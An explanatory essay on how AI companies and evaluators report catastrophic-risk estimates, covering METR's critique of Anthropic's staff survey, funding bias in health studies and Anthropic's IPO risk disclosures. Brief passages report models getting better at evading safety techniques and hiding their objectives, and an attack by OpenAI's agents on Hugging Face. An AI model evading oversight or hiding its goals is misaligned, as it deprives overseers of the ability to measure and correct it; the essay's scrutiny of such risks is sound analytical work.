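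The company could have reported a margin of error of about 86 to 93 percent from its 300 attempts, but it was right to leave this out of the headline. The margin covers only chance variation in a test of that size. It doesn't account for the much larger doubt about whether staff behave like real attackers, so printing it beside the 90 percent would make that figure look better supported than it is.

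The assumption that safeguards will stay on matters because companies do get this wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. In the invented company's case, suppose that 5 percent of attempts go through a product with the safeguards off, and that the safeguards stop 90 percent of the rest. The risk is then 1/100 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or 1.45 in 1,000. The lapse raises the risk by almost half, and by more if attackers learn which product to use.

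Whether the company considers a risk of 2 in 1,000 acceptable is a risk management decision. It belongs in a separate paragraph from the disclosure, with the benefits and the company's reasons, as both the EU code and Anthropic's policy require. This lets a reader accept the estimate and still reject the decision.

### A poor version

The same company, with the same evidence, could have published this instead.

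> Following rigorous testing, and using conservative assumptions throughout, we estimate that the risk of catastrophic misuse of our model is very low, at 0.1 percent. Our industry-leading safeguards are 90 percent effective.

Both figures come from the company's own analysis, but the statement presents 0.1 percent, the result for the better of its two cases, as an unconditional forecast. The company thinks there is a one in five chance that the risk is five times as high. A regulator that tolerates a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would let the company continue after reading this version, although the company's overall forecast is nearly double that limit.

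The statement also gives no period. A risk of 0.1 percent a year comes to about 1 percent over ten years, and a risk of 0.5 percent a year comes to nearly 5 percent. Readers who took an annual risk of 0.1 percent for the risk over the model's whole life would badly underestimate it. The statement doesn't define "catastrophic" either, so some readers will think of 50 deaths and others of human extinction.

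The claim of "conservative assumptions throughout" is false. The company was cautious about whether attackers could do the laboratory work but optimistic about its safeguards, and the optimistic assumption lowers the figure to 0.1 percent. Readers can't see this because the disclosure leaves out the estimate without safeguards, which is 1 in 100. A reader who knows that the risk would be ten times higher without safeguards will ask how the company tested them. She would then learn that the team that built the safeguards tested them with 300 attempts of its own, which "rigorous testing" doesn't convey.

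The label "very low" reassures readers but adds no information to the number. If the company later lost confidence in its safeguards, it could change the label to "low" without readers knowing why, or keep "very low" while the risk doubled.

If a press release has no room for seven paragraphs, the company can give the estimate under both assumptions in one sentence: "We estimate the risk of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people at 1 in 1,000 a year if our safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts, and 5 in 1,000 if they stop half." This is about as long as the poor version, and a link to the full disclosure can supply what it leaves out.

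## How audience and incentives change what is reported

An author can disclose every assumption and still have chosen the ones that suit whoever pays her. In health research, teams with different funders have often studied the same substance, so researchers can measure how much their findings differ.

### Funding and findings in health research

By the end of 2004, researchers had published 115 animal studies of low doses of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics. Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes sorted these studies by funder in a 2005 review. They reported that 94 of the 104 government-funded studies found significant effects, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did.

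A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Vom Saal was already a prominent critic of BPA and had a position to defend, but anyone can check his count against the papers. He and Hughes also suggested possible reasons for the gap. BPA partly imitates oestrogen, and many of the studies that found no effect used a strain of rat that responds weakly to that hormone. Some industry-funded teams had also ignored their positive controls, which are animals given a substance known to have the effect. If those animals don't react either, the experiment could not have detected harm from BPA.

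Funding doesn't explain the whole dispute. Defenders of the industry studies note that these were often larger than academic ones and followed stricter laboratory rules. Public bodies have disagreed too. In 2018, US government scientists reported minimal effects at low doses in a large study. In 2023, the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake by a factor of 20,000.

Funding may also affect how researchers interpret other people's studies. In 2013 Maira Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues examined 18 conclusions from systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks lead to weight gain. The reviews covered much the same literature. Reviewers who reported no conflict of interest with the food industry identified the drinks as a possible cause in 10 of their 12 conclusions, while those with a conflict called the evidence insufficient in five of their six.

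### Why a funding statement is not enough

A reader could tell from funding statements which 11 of the BPA studies to be careful with. To decide how much to discount them, she would also need to know how likely each study was to find no harm even if BPA is harmful.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is an even chance that a chemical is harmful, then reads a study that found no effect. Assume that any study would find no effect if the chemical were harmless. If this study had only a 10 percent chance of missing a real effect, the probability that the chemical is harmful falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. If it used rats that are insensitive to the chemical and had a 90 percent chance of missing a real effect, the probability falls only to 47 percent. The manufacturer could have funded either study, so a reader who ignores all industry-funded research would discard the sensitive study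 as well as the insensitive one.

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed research on drug and device studies for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Industry-sponsored studies were 34 percent more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions, and the usual checks for bias, such as whether a trial was blinded, did not explain the difference.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. When the experimenters told the volunteers about this incentive, these advisers exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

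### A survey of 16 staff

Readers of a company's risk report already know who paid for it. When Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research "very low" in February 2026, readers still needed to know whether its method could have detected a higher risk.

The rating covered Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, and the company's weaker models. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in important fields. The company used AI research, the field it knows best, as an early warning for the other fields.

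Anthropic's automated tests now gave only weak support to the claim that the model fell short of an entry-level researcher. On one internal set of research tasks, the model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most of them. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided that it could rule out a match with an entry-level researcher if a model scored below 0.6. The test therefore couldn't rule out a match, although the score didn't prove there was one.

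Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model was more likely than not to become a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met this threshold. They said, among other gaps, that it could not manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself.

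This was thin evidence for such an important threat. Anthropic's best guess was that automated research would be the threat most likely to transform the world, and it thought the value at stake could be a multiple of what the other threats put at risk. Its section on automated research is five pages, while its section on sabotage is 45.

### METR's objections

In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR graded each problem it found as minor, significant or critical. METR defines a significant issue as one that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the Risk Report's main conclusion, and a critical issue as one that probably would affect that conclusion. It found no critical issues.

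The lowest answer to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Somebody who put the chance at 49 percent had to choose the same answer as somebody who put it at one in a million. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40 percent, Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR graded this problem as significant and suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people write in any percentage.

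Five of the 16 employees surveyed had at first chosen a different answer. After contacting them, Anthropic wrote that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had formed a lower opinion of the model on reflection. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to imply a low risk in a conversation than in a survey. But it considered the problem minor and said it had no reason to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

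Checking only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose four people misread the question, and two overstate the model's ability and two understate it. A researcher who follows up only the high answers will correct the two high ones and leave the two low ones in the results. Anthropic could have avoided this by asking all 16 people to confirm what they meant.

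One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but counted the missing answer as a no in its summary. METR graded this as significant in its original review. According to METR, the accurate summary was that one participant gave no direct answer and the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50 percent.

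The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety system that calls for stronger protections, and the survey's opening sentence described staff's answers as a main input to "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought the title and wording could nudge employees towards understating the model's capabilities, though it didn't think mentioning the survey's purpose was inappropriate. It graded this problem as minor too.

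METR also graded the small sample size as a minor problem. If Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random and all of them had sincerely said no, up to about 17 percent of its technical staff could still have disagreed (at 95 percent confidence). That is a real weakness, but even a thousand people choosing "under 50 percent" would not have shown that the risk was very low.

A more basic objection is that people may be poor judges of how AI affects their work. METR graded this objection as significant and based it on its own trials with programmers. In one from 2025, experienced developers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when they had taken 19 percent longer. Overestimating the speedup would make a model look more capable than it is, so this error may have led Anthropic's staff to overstate the risk.

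The remaining significant issues are with the argument built on the survey. Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger, because progress could still speed up dramatically if AI ran all the experiments and wrote all the code while people chose the research direction. Anthropic also gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably true but said it lacked the expertise to check.

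| Problem | METR's grade | Likely effect on the apparent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer covered everything under 50% | Significant | Lower |
| Missing answer counted as a no | Significant | Lower |
| Case ruled out only full automation | Significant | Lower |
| AI research assumed to give early warning | Significant | Lower, if another field comes first |
| Staff may misjudge what AI can do | Significant | Unclear, possibly higher |
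| Follow-up only with people who gave worrying answers | Minor | Lower |
| Title and wording of the survey | Minor | Lower |
| Only 16 responses | Minor | Either |

Six of the eight problems make the risk look lower, as one would expect if incentives had influenced the work. But METR's job was to ask whether the risk could be higher than Anthropic said, so it was more likely to notice problems of that kind. A reviewer looking for exaggeration might have found a few that make the risk look higher.

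METR still agreed with the rating, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic could not have cited that record in February. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

Anthropic also gave METR unpublished material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR considered meaningful further evidence that the risk was low. The company therefore published a weaker case than it could have made, which it would be unlikely to do if it were planning to deceive. It seems more likely that its staff already believed the risk was low and did not try very hard to prove themselves wrong.

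METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer, so it wrote an updated review that omitted this issue and a minor one. METR (2026) published both versions but recommends the original, which assesses what Anthropic had published. Anthropic has since given similar advice about a different kind of test. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company told other developers that the results of model safety tests can change with the question format and the arrangement of answer options.

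### The company's veto

METR disclosed in an appendix that Anthropic had a general right to stop publication of the review because the process was still a pilot. A nondisclosure agreement also let the company remove sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing and allowed publication, although the review was unfavourable.

This is to Anthropic's credit, but a veto matters even when a company seldom uses it. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, four favourable and six unfavourable, and companies block half of the unfavourable ones. The public sees four favourable reviews and three unfavourable ones, and wrongly concludes that most reviews are favourable. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had not been published.

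A company's veto over publication can also change what an evaluator writes. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and readers of the final version can't tell whether anyone softened the wording before publication. METR wants future agreements to limit companies to redactions. Its agreements with the four companies it assessed for its *Frontier Risk Report* gave them no right to approve the industry-wide publication, though METR warned that this pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability".

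Removing the veto still leaves the evaluator dependent on the company for access. METR had already assessed an earlier Anthropic report in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms. It would help if somebody other than company management commissioned the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to request one, but had not done so for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about it. (METR did review the section on misalignment.)

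### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic wrote for a different audience when it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 1 June 2026, it confidentially submitted a draft of its Form S-1, the document US companies file before their first public share sale, and announced the submission the same day (Anthropic, 2026). Reporters saw versions of the form before the company made it public on 26 October.

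Anthropic's IPO filing lists risks on 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section contains 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. In that section, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In February, it had rated three of its four catastrophic threats "very low" and the other "low".

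Both can be true, partly because they cover different periods. Anthropic planned to publish a new risk report every three to six months, so each one describes the danger from models that already exist, but somebody who buys shares may own them for decades. If the annual risk is 1 in 10,000 this year and rises tenfold each year as models improve, it is very low now, but the chance of a catastrophe within four years is about 11 percent.

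The February report and the warning to investors also cover different systems. The report concerns Anthropic's own models and safeguards, and even its absolute ratings assume that other developers resemble Anthropic. The warning covers advanced AI from any developer. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic says in the filing that an accident with another company's model could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt its business.

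The legal purpose also differs, because US law requires a company to tell investors what might reduce the value of their shares. Investors can sue if the company leaves out something important, but it faces little penalty for listing too much. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A risk factor only has to be possible and important, so readers can infer almost nothing about how likely it is from its presence in a filing.

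In its S-1 filing, Anthropic describes concerns that advanced AI would pose existential risks if developers built and ran it without enough safeguards, particularly if people misused it or let it act with great autonomy. It acknowledges that some of its staff share these concerns, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In September, one Anthropic employee had publicly put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent, according to *How do you price the end of the world?* (Semafor, 2026). Investors cannot learn from the filing how common such views are among staff or whether the company agrees with them.

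Some of what Anthropic tells investors does overlap with its risk reports. It says that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result". This warning concerns its present models, and its low ratings for misalignment depend on being able to measure their alignment. The higher misalignment rating in August is at least consistent with the warning. If the rating had stayed the same, readers would have had good reason to ask why.

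The filing also considers harm to a different group, investors, and lists catastrophe as a threat to the share price alongside chip shortages and lawsuits. In a Fortune opinion piece, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. Anthropic's risk reports come closest to one, although they cover only four threats.

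### Hype and understatement

People accuse AI companies both of exaggerating the danger and of playing it down. Those who allege exaggeration think that calling a product powerful enough to end civilization also advertises it. Some in Silicon Valley say that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, overstates the risks to help the company's reputation and business, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He replied that his concerns are genuine and that people can check some of his claims now, while others depend on the future.

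Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports that President Trump called warnings about existential risk from AI "a hoax", and that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, called them a "distraction". Chinese state media described Anthropic's stance as a response to competition from China. These critics have incentives too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, and the Trump administration is in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of Anthropic's models.

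*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial reprinted in The Korea Times, makes the criticism more carefully. It points out that there is no expert consensus that extinction is likely, and that investigators traced recent incidents with AI agents mainly to poor oversight and engineering flaws, which known security practices can fix. This is a fair argument against panic, but the lack of consensus does not mean experts agree that extinction is unlikely, and poor oversight is one way a catastrophe could happen.

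The opposite charge comes from people who take the danger very seriously. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones and tries to sound like a normal business. He compares the filing with what he believes about AI, and thinks the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Mills, writing about the same document for Axios, compares it with what other companies tell investors and calls its risk factors the wildest in history.

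Anthropic has rated its models' risks "very low", yet Amodei, its chief executive, said in September 2025 that there is a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". The first statement doesn't fit the charge that Anthropic advertises its models as dangerous, and the second doesn't fit the charge that it hides the danger. They are easier to understand as statements for different purposes. Customers and regulators want to hear that today's product is safe, while investors and new recruits want to hear that the technology will change the world. An honest company that thought the danger lay mostly in the future would say the same two things, so we can't tell from the pattern alone whether Anthropic is sincere.

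A warning in a share prospectus is weak evidence of sincerity because it protects the company from lawsuits. Actions that go against the company's interests are better evidence. Anthropic disclosed a lapse in its biological-weapons filters, which was embarrassing and did not make its models look impressive. The lapse involved about 50,000 contractors, according to The Next Web. Anthropic also reported slowing some of its training to improve safety, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company will not slow the wider pace of development unless the rest of the industry does.

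Claims that a risk was understated have better support where outsiders have been able to check the estimate. METR found specific flaws in one rating, and most of them made the risk look lower. Nobody can check Amodei's 25 percent in the same way, because he hasn't published a calculation behind it, so critics can reasonably give it little weight. But his motives don't show that it is too high, because even if he gained from saying 25 percent, the true figure could be 2 percent or 50 percent.

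Amodei's 25 percent estimate has also become more alarming as others repeated it. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he was talking about outcomes that could destabilise society, create existential threats or involve severe misuse. Nolan gives Amodei's estimate as between 10 and 25 percent and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, a much narrower outcome. Journalists also have audiences, and some of what looks like company hype may come from the journalists.

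### Publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face, wants readers to depend less on anybody's motives. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means.

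Cotra thinks it is premature to expect outside evaluators to verify companies' safety claims, which is the role much of the discussion has assumed they would play. Most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She would have evaluators work more like scientists, proposing hypotheses about the risk and looking for ways to test them.

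She expects companies to benefit because they could copy what works. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so they learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents, which seldom give enough detail. Scientists outside the industry could also join the discussion. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company employees from moving fast, so they might balance speed and safety differently. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

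Anthropic disclosed publicly that five survey respondents had first answered differently, but METR learned the survey's questions through private correspondence. If Anthropic had published the questions with the risk report, any reader could have seen that the lowest answer option was "under 50 percent". Publishing all 16 answers from before and after the follow-up would also have revealed the missing answer.

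Cotra acknowledges that evaluators have limited time and must let companies remove trade secrets. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had an appendix on its methods, but METR did not publish its code or prompts. Some evidence should also stay private because it would help attackers, such as a full record of what a model told testers about making a pathogen. Readers will therefore still have to rely on somebody's judgment in the area where mistakes could be most deadly.

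A more serious limit is that companies select the evidence evaluators see, so an evaluator can publish all of it without knowing what the company withheld. Companies may also share less if they expect publication. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material that strengthened its case, and it might have been more reluctant to share material that weakened it. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing what they requested but did not receive, along with their findings.

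### Signs of incentive effects

A reader without access to a company or its data can still look for signs that incentives have influenced an estimate. Honest authors will show some of these signs too, so any one of them is only a reason to check the estimate more closely.

Readers can best check a risk estimate by asking what result the method would have given if the risk were high. An experiment on rats that are insensitive to a chemical will show no harm whether or not the chemical harms people, and a survey whose lowest answer is "under 50 percent" can't distinguish a tiny risk from a large one. If the author would probably have reported the same result either way, it is not evidence about the size of the risk.

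Uneven checking, as in Anthropic's follow-up of its survey, is another sign that incentives have affected what is reported. A campaign group that looks for errors only in studies that find no harm is also checking unevenly, but in the opposite direction. A report should say how many results the author rechecked, why she chose those and whether she treated the rest the same way.

Readers should also notice when an organization changes a measure just after an unwelcome result. Anthropic relied on its survey after Opus 4.6 had passed the threshold on an automated test, and in its August report it changed its threshold for the automation of AI research. There can be good reasons for such changes, because old tests do become too easy. In that case, an author can publish results on both the old and new measures for at least one more report.

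Summaries often omit qualifications made in the analysis. In a table in its February report, Anthropic rated novel chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", but immediately below the table it wrote that risks were low for each of its priority threats, without mentioning the uncertainty. Mowshowitz complains of a similar problem in the August report, where he says Anthropic in several places accepts a version of one of his objections but leaves its conclusion unchanged. An author who accepts an objection should say how much it changed her estimate, even if it had no effect.

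When an organisation seems to tell two audiences different things, the reader should check whether the statements cover the same period, systems and harm. If they do and still differ, one is probably wrong. The reader should be most suspicious when a fact relevant to both statements appears in only one. For example, if a company tells investors that its safeguards may fail, its public risk estimate should account for that chance.

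Readers can also judge an estimate better if they know who could have stopped its publication and what the author would have lost by reaching a different answer. An evaluator might lose access to a company, and a company might have to delay a product. A safety organisation might lose donations if it found that a danger was small. An estimate deserves more trust when publishing it goes against the author's interests, as when METR criticised a company that could have blocked its review.
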